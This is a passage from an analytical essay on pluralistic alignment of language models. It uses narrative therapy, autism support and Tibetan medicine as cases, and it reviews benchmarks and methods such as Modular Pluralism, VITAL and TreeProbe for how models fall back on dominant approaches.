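Refusal therefore works best for knowledge that nobody has published. Out of respect for Indigenous sovereignty, Azin and colleagues limited IKTRACE to searching existing literature, which leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. When an approach is already partly public, practitioners who refuse withhold their own account but leave the outsiders' account available. A model would still learn from Beck and colleagues that narrative therapy lets patients adopt any story that suits them. The clinic whose funding application a model misread would also find it harder to call the result a hermeneutical injustice if its own profession had chosen to keep the better descriptions private.

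A community's language or practice may also lose users. Chang hypothesizes that if AI tools work reliably only in Mandarin or English, people may use Hakka less without valuing it any less. Similarly, people could use a therapy less if chatbots offer a poor version of it but a convincing version of its main rival.

Practitioners could compromise by keeping their transcripts in their own collection and letting a model search it on agreed terms. They could then remove a document or end the arrangement. But this would not improve other chatbots.

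A narrative therapy association with fifty annotated transcripts would have to choose whether to give them to developers. Doing so might help future models produce better questions, but the association could not take the transcripts back or control how models use them. If it withheld them, it would keep that control, but models would still learn narrative therapy largely from people who do not practise it.

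## The view that pluralistic alignment can restore minority approaches

Post-training usually rewards the answer that most raters prefer, so a model that had learned from a narrative therapy association's fifty transcripts might still seldom use them. Supporters of pluralistic alignment think a model should instead serve people who reasonably disagree. Its answers could then include a minority approach before anyone has settled which approach is best.

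### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of "pluralistic". In their notation, a model M receives a query x and gives a response y.

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will consider at a given time. If R is the set of reasonable pairs of query and answer, the window for a query is W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x).
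- Steerable pluralism means adopting a requested perspective. The user names an attribute a, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and the response M(x, a) must be consistent with a or follow from it.
- Distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of answers. For a population G, the model gives each answer as often as G does, so P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

Suppose a parent asks how to help a child who avoids eye contact, and that autism professionals would give three answers, in proportions invented here for illustration. Seventy percent would teach the child to make eye contact, using prompts and rewards. Twenty-five percent would follow the child's lead in play and work on communication generally. The other five percent, who are neurodiversity-affirming practitioners, would leave eye contact alone and ask the child's teachers to stop treating it as a sign of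 attention.

A perfect Overton model would describe all three answers in one reply and give the evidence for each to avoid false balance. A perfect steerable model would explain how to find out what makes eye contact uncomfortable and what the adults could change, but only after the parent asked for affirming support. A perfect distributional model would give one answer at a time, and only five parents in a hundred would get the affirming one.

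Distributional pluralism therefore reproduces a minority approach's small share. A parent who asked a perfect distributional model three times would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of seeing the affirming answer at least once. This is better than a model that always gives the most common answer and so never mentions the approach, but it only keeps the approach from disappearing. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks such as simulating a population's survey responses, where the user wants to know the proportions.

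The result also depends on which population G is. If G were autistic adults, the affirming answer might be the most common one. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general model such as ChatGPT, but don't answer the question.

Even a close match can hide an omission. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, illustrate this with total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

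TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

In their example, respondents split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. In the eye-contact example, moving the affirming practitioners' five percentage points to the play-based answer would give a distance of 0.05.

Steerable pluralism is the closest of the three to what a marginalized profession needs, because fallback happens when someone has asked for a particular approach. However, it is easy to mistake a change in the answers for a faithful answer. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how far an instruction moves a model towards the people it is supposed to represent:

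Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H).

Here D is a distance such as total variation, P₀ is the model's default distribution, P_s is its distribution after the instruction, and P_H is the distribution among the people themselves. Suppose every affirming practitioner would advise leaving eye contact alone, and a model gives that advice in 5% of its answers by default and in 50% when a parent asks for affirming support. The distance falls from 0.95 to 0.50, so Δ is 0.45, a large improvement, but half the parents who asked for affirming support would still get something else.

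### Who decides which answers are reasonable

An Overton model can include the affirming answer only if someone has counted it as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then narrowing the list, for example by polling people on which are reasonable or requiring a minimum level of support. A minimum of 10% of professionals would exclude the affirming answer.

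If the reference set left out the affirming answer, the usual scores would count against a model that gave it. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of the reference answers that a model gives, and validity as the share of the model's answers that are in the reference set. With only the other two answers in the reference set, a model that gave all three would score 100% on coverage but 67% on validity, while a model that gave only those two would score 100% on both.

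Removing the minimum level of support is not a good solution either, because it would also admit facilitated communication, which still has supporters despite failing controlled tests. Counting supporters can't distinguish an approach that failed a fair test from one that nobody has tested. A better rule would exclude claims that have failed and admit untested approaches, labeled as untested. But if everyone applying the rule comes from the dominant approach, they may not notice which of their own standards are in dispute.

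Wu and Bodhwani point out that the Overton window could vary from group to group. A researcher could ask autistic adults, or affirming practitioners, which answers they consider defensible. Four of the studies that met the survey's criteria were on Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population without dividing it by country or group.

### How Modular Pluralism works

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to build all three forms. The system combines a large model with smaller ones that represent different communities.

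1. The researchers take a small model, Mistral-7B, and fine-tune copies of it on text from different communities. Their main version has six copies, which learned from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.
2. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it.
3. The large model uses the comments in a way that depends on the form of pluralism. For an Overton answer, it summarises all of them. For a steerable answer, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and writes a reply based on it. For a distributional answer, it works out its answer probabilities once for each comment and takes a weighted average.

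The average is d = Σ wᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the distribution the large model produces after reading comment i, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. The large model needs no retraining, so the method can be used with some commercial models.

Feng and colleagues report that the system improved coverage of diverse values by 68.5% on average. It also made models better at predicting how particular groups of Americans answer survey questions. With post-trained models, the gain over the best alternative averaged 8.9% and was largest for groups defined by political party, at 12.8%, which is consistent with the community models having been trained on political text.

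Feng and colleagues propose adding a model for any community that is missing. This would appeal to a marginalized profession, but the problem of coverage recurs. Wu and Bodhwani note that no choice of weights can recover a perspective absent from all the components. If every dᵢ gives the affirming answer a probability of zero, the weighted average is also zero.

Narrative therapists write far less than left-leaning Americans do, so a community model trained on the little text that circulates about narrative therapy might learn only its slogan. A few dozen annotated sessions might be enough to fine-tune a useful small model, but the experiments with political news don't show whether they would be.

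How to weight the models is also a political question. If each model counts equally, a school of therapy that splits into two models doubles its influence without gaining any practitioners. If weights follow population shares, a small profession gets a small weight, which returns it to the 5% in the eye-contact example.

### VITAL, a test on health questions

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested whether Modular Pluralism works for health. They built a benchmark of 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions from existing collections of moral dilemmas, surveys and opinion polls. One situation is "Abstain from vaccination". One question asks whether the parent of a very overweight 12-year-old should enforce a diet or let him be. People checked a tenth of the items and judged about 80% of those to be about health.

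Each form of pluralism has its own measure:

- For Overton pluralism (1,649 items), software checks what percentage of a list of relevant values the answer expresses. For abstaining from vaccination, the list includes health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.
- For steerable pluralism (15,340 items), the score is the percentage of answers that reflect the requested value or group.
- For distributional pluralism (1,857 items), the score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and the expected distribution. Like total variation, it is zero for a perfect match.

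Shetty and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, including ChatGPT and several versions of Llama 2. They compared Modular Pluralism with prompts that simply told the model to be pluralistic. Feng and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison, using instructions such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives."

Plain prompting covered more values than Modular Pluralism in all eight post-trained models. With ChatGPT, prompting scored 32.2% and Modular Pluralism 18.1%. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they scored 33.0% and 14.8%. Prompting also covered more values in six of the eight versions without post-training. The two best methods on steerability for every model were prompting and asking the question with no special instruction. Modular Pluralism did better on distributional pluralism, where it was sometimes the best method.

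The coverage measure favours long answers because the software checks one sentence at a time. Prompted answers averaged 11 to 18 sentences, compared with 5 to 11 for Modular Pluralism. Human judges rated Modular Pluralism more favourably than GPT-4 did, though they also preferred the prompted answers overall. The true gap is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

The community models' comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, but the final answers covered only 15% to 25%. Part of the loss is explained by length, since six comments contain more sentences than one summary. Shetty and colleagues also found that the large model favoured comments according to their position in the prompt. A small model could therefore describe narrative therapy correctly, and the large model could still leave it out of the summary.

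Specialised health knowledge did not help much. When Shetty and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned for mental health, coverage rose from 23.7% to 24.9% with plain prompting but fell from 15.2% to 12.0% with Modular Pluralism.

### Newer methods for health

Two later methods do not need community text. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, *EthosAgents*, in which a model invents six characters for each question. Each character has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who cares about collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. Another model writes a comment on behalf of each character, and the main model combines the comments, as in Modular Pluralism.

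Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, change the model's internal activity instead. A model represents text at each layer as a long list of numbers, h. From contrasting examples, the researchers estimate a direction v that corresponds to a value such as tradition or fairness. They then add a multiple of it while the model writes:

ĥ = h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. The system has directions for 31 values, including Ubuntu, Confucianism, honour and karma. It picks the six most relevant to a question, writes a separate comment for each and combines them.

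The table shows value coverage on VITAL's Overton items for the seven post-trained models that all three teams tested. The scores for an explicit instruction to be pluralistic come from Shetty and colleagues, because neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues compared their method with such an instruction.

| Model | No special instruction | Plain prompting | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
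|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

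EthosAgents beat plain prompting, which just adds a sentence to the prompt, on only three of the seven models. VISPA beat it on all seven, but by only two or three points on five of them.

Steering has improved even less. When Zhong and colleagues reran Modular Pluralism on its own general steering tests with Llama 2 13B, it scored 34.5%, compared with 37.7% for EthosAgents and 37.3% for VISPA.

Inventing characters removes the need for a corpus, but the characters can reflect only what the model has already learned. A narrative therapist invented by the model would probably ask about evidence too. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that a plausible synthetic character is not equivalent to a real respondent. Adding more characters also has quickly diminishing returns. With Qwen2.5 7B, coverage was 38.0% with one character, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six.

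VISPA might do more for a method that a model has learned but does not use. Zheng and colleagues say that users can add new values without fine-tuning the model. In principle, someone could collect pairs of replies to the same client, one from a narrative therapist and one from a cognitive therapist, and look for a direction that separates them. But nobody knows whether a whole method of working has such a direction, and if the model has never learned the method, there will be nothing to strengthen.

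### Training a model to give many answers

In early work on Overton pluralism, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether ordinary post-training already produced it. Their paper, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compares Llama 2 before and after post-training, using five answers to each of 434 controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. After post-training, the five answers were much more alike, but each was about eleven times as long and more likely to present both sides, so the variety once spread across several answers now appeared within each one.

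Lake and colleagues also looked for useful information that post-training had removed, and found little. But GPT-4 rated what was useful, so the study would not have counted the loss of a minority approach that GPT-4 rated unhelpful. Peter and colleagues later found that post-training made models mention social and economic solutions to climate change less often, which suggests that a model can present both sides of a yes-or-no question and still offer a narrow list of solutions.

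More recent work trains for Overton pluralism directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, start from a large collection of social situations, each with a list of reference perspectives. The model reads a situation and writes several perspectives followed by a summary. Software then matches the model's perspectives to the reference list, one to one, and calculates two scores:

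- coverage = matched reference perspectives ÷ all reference perspectives
- uniqueness = distinct perspectives ÷ all perspectives the model wrote

Suppose the list has five perspectives and the model writes four, two of which are paraphrases of each other. If these cover three of the five on the list, coverage is 0.60 and uniqueness is 0.75. Coverage can add up to 1.5 points to the reward, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Without the uniqueness reward, the answers kept getting longer because writing more could raise coverage.

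The method works well by its own measure. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 27.3 out of 100 when explicitly prompted for many perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without that prompt. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with an explicit prompt, the same score as Modular Pluralism with a newer summarising model.

The trained Qwen3-8B lost its advantage over GPT-5.4 on a different test. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes OvertonBench as a measure of viewpoint coverage based on human judgments, and PluralEval as a comparison of models' answers with real crowd discussions. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, which covers social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, Qwen3-8B 0.428 and Modular Pluralism 0.389. Some of what the small model learned evidently carried over to the new test, but part of its earlier lead came from training on the same kind of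 list that the first test used.

For a marginalized profession, the main difficulty is the list of perspectives. A language model generated it, and people then reviewed it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may favour the values of majority groups. If the list for a child who avoids eye contact lacks the affirming answer, giving that answer does not count towards a model's coverage, and further training will not add it to the list. If practitioners wrote a better list, training on it would be straightforward.

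### Whether a method for values can repair a lack of competence

These methods and benchmarks mostly address values and opinions. Fallback looks like a different problem, in which the model fails to do what a competent practitioner would do next. When the model asked the client in Failure for evidence, it chose the wrong question, and more respect for autonomy would not have helped it find the right one.

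VITAL's coverage measure shows how serious this objection is. It adds points for the values an answer mentions but never subtracts points for what the answer recommends. Take the support plan that used warm language about respecting difference and then set a weekly target for eye contact. Software that detects values would credit the warm language for autonomy and inclusion, and the target would not lower the score. A benchmark of this kind could reward fallback. Zheng and colleagues accept that the existing measures may miss the depth and appropriateness of an answer.

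The matching software that Fu and colleagues use could have a similar weakness. A narrative therapist would accept the question "When have you acted against what Failure tells you?" but not "What evidence is there that what Failure tells you is true?" Sentence similarity is a poor way to tell these questions apart because they share much of their wording.

Still, values and competence overlap, more in some professions than in others. Whether to train eye contact depends partly on whether looking less autistic is a benefit. A model that stopped treating that as a benefit would drop the weekly target, so steering by values could repair some fallback in autism support. It would help less in narrative therapy, because cognitive therapists also want the client to feel less of a failure and differ mainly in method. It would help least in Tibetan medicine, because someone can respect the tradition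 without knowing which remedy suits which pulse.

The objection also applies more to the data than to the idea. Sorensen and colleagues allow the attribute in steerable pluralism to be a framework or a philosophical school, and they mention steering towards therapeutic values as a use in mental health. The attribute a in their definition, M(x, a), could be narrative therapy. Researchers have mostly chosen values, political groups and nationalities because survey answers for these already exist.

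*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to clinical practice. It has 50 cases in which a physician must choose between two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. Each option favours some of four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Twenty-five physicians and twelve models made these choices, and each model answered every case ten times.

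The physicians were divided in 24 of the 50 cases, with neither option winning more than 70% of their votes. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians. The models clearly fail the distributional standard. This matters because one popular model could apply the same priorities to millions of patients who would otherwise have seen doctors with differing priorities.

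Yet even this benchmark tests a choice between options that ordinary medicine already offers. A physician who holds the patient and one who does not can explain their decisions in the same terms. A model could match the physicians' votes exactly and still be unable to conduct a narrative conversation or plan affirming support.

### What clinical reasoning would require

The first addition is a different kind of reference answer. A benchmark for narrative therapy would need unfinished conversations, each with the next moves that experienced narrative therapists would accept. There would usually be several acceptable moves, because practitioners of one school also differ. In Sorensen and colleagues' notation, this combines two forms of pluralism into a window W(x, a), the set of reasonable answers to x within approach a. Wu and Bodhwani suggest a separate window for each group, which has the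 same structure.

The benchmark should also include examples of fallback, such as the three-sentence reply about Failure, as tempting wrong answers. A model should lose points for choosing one, even though the answer mentions the right things. Some cases should continue for many turns, since an early mistake can redirect a whole session.

Other cases should be ones where the approaches agree. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may exaggerate the differences between groups when asked to represent one of them. For example, if a client mentions suicide, responding with another question about Failure's influence would be a dangerous caricature of narrative therapy.

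Existing methods could then use this material with fairly modest changes. Fu and colleagues' training could reward moves that practitioners accept instead of coverage of a list of values, though it would need a better measure than sentence similarity. Modular Pluralism could train the narrative model on records of practice instead of news and opinion. It should then pass that model's reply to the user unchanged, or let the model conduct the whole conversation, because much of the content seems to disappear in summarising. If there is very little text, retrieval would be more practical than training.

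In Chandak and colleagues' procedure, a language model drafted the cases, and one physician approved, edited or rejected each one. A second physician then judged it without seeing the first one's verdict. The physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts and had edited nearly half of the remaining 50. A professional association could manage a project of that size. Fifty cases would be far too few to train a model, but the association could use them to test whether any of these methods reduces fallback. Counting the values in an answer cannot establish that.

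## Whether the model lacks the approach or prefers the dominant one: Tibetan medicine

A benchmark can detect that a model falls back on the dominant approach without showing whether the model lacks the marginalized approach or has learned it and doesn't use it. Exam scores like those Huang and colleagues collected for Chinese medicine can't separate these cases, because they don't show which medical system a wrong answer came from. TreeProbe, Zhang and colleagues' test of Tibetan medicine, does record this.

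### Wind, bile and phlegm

Tibetan medicine's main text is the *Four Tantras*, a twelfth-century work that combines Indian, Chinese and Greco-Arab ideas with Buddhist thought. *Tibetan ‘wind’ and ‘wind’ illnesses* (Yoeli-Tlalim, 2010) describes Tibetan medicine's theory of three processes in the body and mind: *rlung* (wind), *mkhris pa* (bile) and *bad kan* (phlegm). A person falls ill when one of them becomes excessive, deficient or disturbed. The immediate cause may be poor food, overwork, cold weather or grief. The underlying cause is one of Buddhism's three mental poisons: attachment for wind, anger for bile and ignorance for phlegm.

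English writers, including Zhang and colleagues, usually call the three processes humours. Even this standard translation replaces a Tibetan category with a European one, and Samuel (2019), in *Unbalanced Flows in the Subtle Body*, thinks the word is best avoided. Physicians in old European medicine tried to keep the humours in balance with one another, whereas any one of the Tibetan processes can do harm by becoming excessive.

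A Tibetan physician asks about the patient's diet and habits, looks at the tongue and urine, and feels the pulse at three places near each wrist. Treatment starts with changes to diet and way of life. If these aren't enough, the physician may add herbal compounds or external therapies such as massage and moxibustion (burning a herb on or near the skin).

Samuel retells a case that the anthropologist Craig Janes recorded in Tibet around 1990. Dawa, a 54-year-old official with the unpopular job of setting prices, came to a Tibetan doctor with dizziness, constant headaches, a wildly beating heart and dreams about her dead father. The doctor diagnosed *snying rlung*, a disorder of the wind in the heart, and told her she would not improve while she kept working. A biomedical doctor might have diagnosed an anxiety disorder and might also have advised rest, but for different reasons. Yoeli-Tlalim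 notes that poor memory, constipation, dizziness and some skin disorders can all come from an excess of wind, in which case a physician could in principle treat them the same way. A model that took the symptoms one at a time would miss this possible common cause.

### Four kinds of answer

Eight native Tibetan speakers with degrees in Tibetan medicine went through the *Four Tantras* and recorded the causes, signs and treatments of 467 diseases. GPT-5.4 turned these records into questions and correct answers, which the annotators then checked and revised. The resulting 4,719 items are in Tibetan and cover the theory of disease, diagnosis and therapy. Of these, 3,289 are multiple-choice questions and 1,430 require a written answer.

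Each multiple-choice question has four options:

- the faithful answer, which the *Four Tantras* supports
- a mistake within Tibetan medicine, such as blaming the wrong humour
- an answer that is right in Chinese medicine but wrong in Tibetan medicine
- an answer that is right in biomedicine but wrong in Tibetan medicine

To get the outside answers, a Tibetan expert rewrote each case in Chinese without terms specific to Tibetan medicine. Three doctors of Chinese medicine and three biomedical doctors then gave the most likely answer in their own system, without seeing the Tibetan answer. The annotators translated these answers into Tibetan. Five experts from the three systems then reviewed each item, and Zhang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. This careful design means that the outside options are what real doctors would say.

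A model that had learned current Tibetan practice could be marked wrong on some questions, because the correct answers follow the *Four Tantras*. Samuel reports that today's clinicians rarely refer to a considerable part of that text, which often matters more for its concepts than for its detailed prescriptions.

The other limit is that, in their published prompts, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to "Choose the most appropriate answer" but never to answer within Tibetan medicine. The language, disease names and symptoms are strong hints, but a model that chooses the biomedical treatment has still followed the instruction. TreeProbe therefore tests whether models follow hints about which system to use, which is close to fallback but not the same.

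### What the six models got right

The table shows multiple-choice accuracy. The overall figures average accuracy over seven kinds of question, first with no example and then with one solved example of the same kind. The last two columns are for questions without an example. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Overall, no example | Overall, one example | Naming the disease | Lifestyle advice |
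|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.55% | 64.27% | 39.43% | 90.14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.89% | 65.90% | 50.29% | 79.88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.10% | 65.47% | 31.43% | 90.74% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.11% | 57.47% | 43.14% | 75.05% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.50% | 43.98% | 35.14% | 77.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.61% | 45.22% | 40.71% | 61.57% |

These six models clearly lacked a good deal of knowledge about Tibetan medicine, though newer ones may well do better. GPT-5.4 named the right disease less than a third of the time. It did far better on lifestyle advice, probably because such advice is similar in many medical systems. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that models can carry over some knowledge of therapy from biomedicine and Chinese medicine. A correct answer about rest or warm clothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any Tibetan medicine.

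In the written answers, fluent Tibetan was a poor sign that the medicine was right. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored between 0.83 and 0.89 for the quality of their Tibetan, but mostly between 0.20 and 0.50 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and fidelity to Tibetan reasoning. GPT-5.4 did the scoring and agreed only moderately with Tibetan physicians, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

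One result suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about external therapies rose from 46.76% to 76.34% when the prompt included one solved example. One example can't teach a model the external therapies for hundreds of diseases, but it may have shown GPT-5.4 that the question called for a Tibetan answer, which the model could then supply.

The example may simply have shown what correct answers look like. GPT-5.4 drafted all the correct answers, and people wrote all the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues excluded the model from writing wrong options so that it would not favour its own work, but this could have made right and wrong answers differ in style. They removed questions that gave the answer away through length, repeated words or tone, and the annotators revised the Tibetan, but subtler differences could remain. Qwen3.5 barely improved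 on the same questions, though it had already scored 76.62% without help.

### Ontology drift and its baseline

Zhang and colleagues use the term ontology drift for errors that replace one medical system's categories with another's. They measure it by comparing the numbers of wrong answers of each kind:

drift = log [(N_Chinese + N_biomedical + 0.5) / (N_Tibetan + 0.5)].

N_Tibetan is the number of mistakes within Tibetan medicine, and the 0.5 keeps the formula working when a count is zero. Zhang and colleagues read any score above zero as a sign that a model's errors drift towards outside medicine. Every model scored above 0.48, with Claude highest at 0.91, and they conclude that the drift is systematic.

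However, the baseline for the drift score should be about ln 2, or 0.69, rather than zero. Two of the three wrong options come from outside systems, so a model that spread its errors evenly would choose an outside option twice as often as the wrong Tibetan one.

Zhang and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but log-odds normally use the natural one. If theirs do, a score of 0.48 means 1.62 (e^0.48) external errors for every Tibetan one, so 62% of the errors are external. A score of 0.91 means 71% are external. If errors were spread evenly, 67% would be external.

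The model with the least drift therefore chose outside answers slightly less often than expected from an even spread, and Claude chose them slightly more often. Claude got roughly 1,900 questions wrong, so its excess is about 90 answers. That is probably more than chance, but much too small to support Zhang and colleagues' explanation that Claude's low accuracy comes from recasting Tibetan medicine as biomedicine. Publishing the counts would show whether they used base-10 logarithms instead, in which case the same scores would mean that 75% to 89% of errors were outside answers, and their claim would stand.

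An even spread is also an imperfect baseline, because a model that knew some Tibetan medicine should rule out many outside answers as foreign, leaving mostly internal errors. For such a model, 62% would be a high share of outside errors. The scores could come from models that know almost nothing about Tibetan medicine, or from models that know something but lean towards other systems.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, use a better measure for a similar problem. They asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in twelve languages without naming a country. For the eleven languages other than English, they then calculated

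bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers.

The expected share allows for local answers that happen to match the American one, such as Indonesia's legal drinking age, which is the same as the United States' in the data. US answers appeared in 50% of responses on average, against an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. The same subtraction on TreeProbe gives a bias towards outside medicine of about 0.05 for Claude and about −0.05 for the model with the least drift.

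TreeProbe gives better evidence about which outside system a model leans towards. Zhang and colleagues compare biomedical errors with Chinese ones using

direction = log [(N_biomedical + 0.5) / (N_Chinese + 0.5)].

Each question has one option of each kind, so the baseline is zero. Claude leaned slightly towards biomedicine, which accounted for 54% of its outside errors (a score of 0.17). GLM-4.7 leaned towards Chinese medicine, which accounted for 63% of its outside errors (−0.52). GPT-5.4 also leaned towards biomedicine, while Gemini and DeepSeek leaned towards Chinese medicine.

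Differences in training text may explain part of this, but the two traditional systems also look alike. *A comparative study on shared-use medicines in Tibetan and Chinese medicine* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists 136 medicines that both systems use. Only 14% serve similar purposes in both, 49% serve different ones, and the rest overlap in part. For example, Chinese physicians use nutmeg for stomach and bowel complaints, while Tibetan physicians also use it for rheumatic heart disease. A model that had learned only the Chinese use would identify nutmeg in a Tibetan prescription but could easily give the wrong reason for it.

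### Questions that the models had already answered correctly

Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether models drift even when they know the Tibetan answer. They used only questions about diet, lifestyle, medication and external therapy that the model had already answered correctly, and only diseases for which experts agreed that the three medical systems offered comparable treatments.

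In one test, models chose among three answers, each correct in its own medical system. Zhang and colleagues expected a model that knew the Tibetan answer to choose it almost every time. Four models chose it in 72% to 85% of cases, Claude in about 58% and DeepSeek in 50%. When Gemini, GLM and Qwen did not choose the Tibetan answer, they mostly chose the Chinese one, while Claude and DeepSeek split about evenly between the other two. Seeing a solved example lowered DeepSeek's rate to 44%.

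These results would be good evidence of preference if one correct answer showed that a model knew the treatment. But a model can also guess. DeepSeek's average accuracy on these four kinds of question was 44%. Suppose that it knew a share k of the answers and guessed evenly among four options on the rest:

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.44.

This gives k ≈ 0.25. Out of 100 questions, DeepSeek would answer 25 from knowledge and guess the other 75, getting about 19 of those right. More than 40% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and all of those guesses would qualify for the further tests.

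We estimate that DeepSeek would choose the Tibetan answer about 72% of the time if it kept every answer it knew and guessed again among three options on the others. Guessing would then account for more than half of its departures. The same calculation gives about 70% for Claude, compared with the 58% observed, and 82% to 90% for the other four models, compared with the 72% to 85% that Zhang and colleagues found. Every model seems to depart from the Tibetan answer more often than guessing would explain, which leaves some room for preference, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

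The calculation is rough because DeepSeek's accuracy ranged from 15.7% on diet to 77.3% on lifestyle. The diet score is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so something was drawing DeepSeek towards the wrong options. However, ignorance could explain this, since a model with knowledge of Chinese dietary advice but not Tibetan would also be drawn to those options.

In the other test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer from each model's favored outside system with a clinically wrong one. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong biomedical answer in 5.8% of cases and Claude in 10.8%. Gemini, GLM and Qwen each chose the wrong Chinese answer in less than 12% of cases. These five models could usually tell a bad outside answer from a good one, so they weren't following an outside system blindly.

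DeepSeek was very different. The table compares its choices in the two tests, neither of which included a solved example. The biomedicine figure in the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures.

| DeepSeek's choice | All three answers correct | Chinese answer replaced with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 50% | 24.0% |
| Chinese | 26.7% | 40.5% |
| Biomedical | 23.0% | 35.5% |

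Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepSeek follows its preferred outside system without checking whether the answer is correct. But I would expect a simple preference for Chinese medicine to produce a different pattern.

DeepSeek chose the Chinese answer more often once it was wrong, and it chose the Tibetan answer half as often even though only a competing option had changed. Its choices in the last column are fairly close to the 33% each that guessing would produce. Perhaps the wrong answers resembled the wording of the questions, or the two tests used different questions. Either way, the most striking result in TreeProbe looks more like a failure to understand the options than a firm preference for Chinese medicine.

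### Weak Tibetan as another explanation

A model might know the treatment for a wind disorder and still fail because it can't read the question properly. Models were very poor at Tibetan not long ago. For *TLUE*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) translated a general-knowledge test from Chinese into Tibetan, and most of the models they tried scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.7% in Chinese and 16.5% in Tibetan. Scores below chance partly reflect replies without a valid choice, but the model plainly had the same general knowledge in both languages.

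The models in TreeProbe are newer, and most of them write good Tibetan, but technical terms may still cause them trouble. *Towards the Roof of the World* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 publications on Tibetan language technology and found only one on clinical or biomedical text. In that one study, software for picking out names and terms scored 94% on news but 71% on medical writing. Tibetan script also doesn't mark where words end, which makes unfamiliar terms harder to recognise.

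A model that reads Tibetan poorly could give answers that look like drift. If it understood only the common words in a question, it might choose whichever option resembled medicine it already knew. Zhang and colleagues suggest presenting the same items in Tibetan, Chinese and English, which would help to show how much of the problem comes from the language.

### A test that would separate ignorance from preference

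TreeProbe gives good evidence that models don't know Tibetan medicine, but only suggestive evidence that they prefer the dominant approach. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to establish that a model knows a particular Tibetan answer before checking whether the model uses it.

An easy improvement would be to ask each question four times, changing the order of the options each time, and keep only the questions that the model always answers correctly. If its guesses are independent, a model that doesn't know the answer to a question will pass this test about once in 256 tries. Under the earlier assumptions, DeepSeek would have guessed the answers to about 1% of its remaining questions, instead of more than 40%.

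Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested more directly whether models lack facts from Wikipedia or fail to recall them. They gave models the text leading up to a fact and asked them to complete it. A model that usually succeeded had evidently stored the fact. They then asked about the same fact in different ways without the surrounding text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without working through the question first. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much harder to recall.

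The *Four Tantras* may be less well represented in training text than even an obscure Wikipedia page, so these percentages probably don't apply to it, but the method does. A researcher could give a model a passage from the *Four Tantras* that stops just before the treatment and check whether the model supplies the right one.

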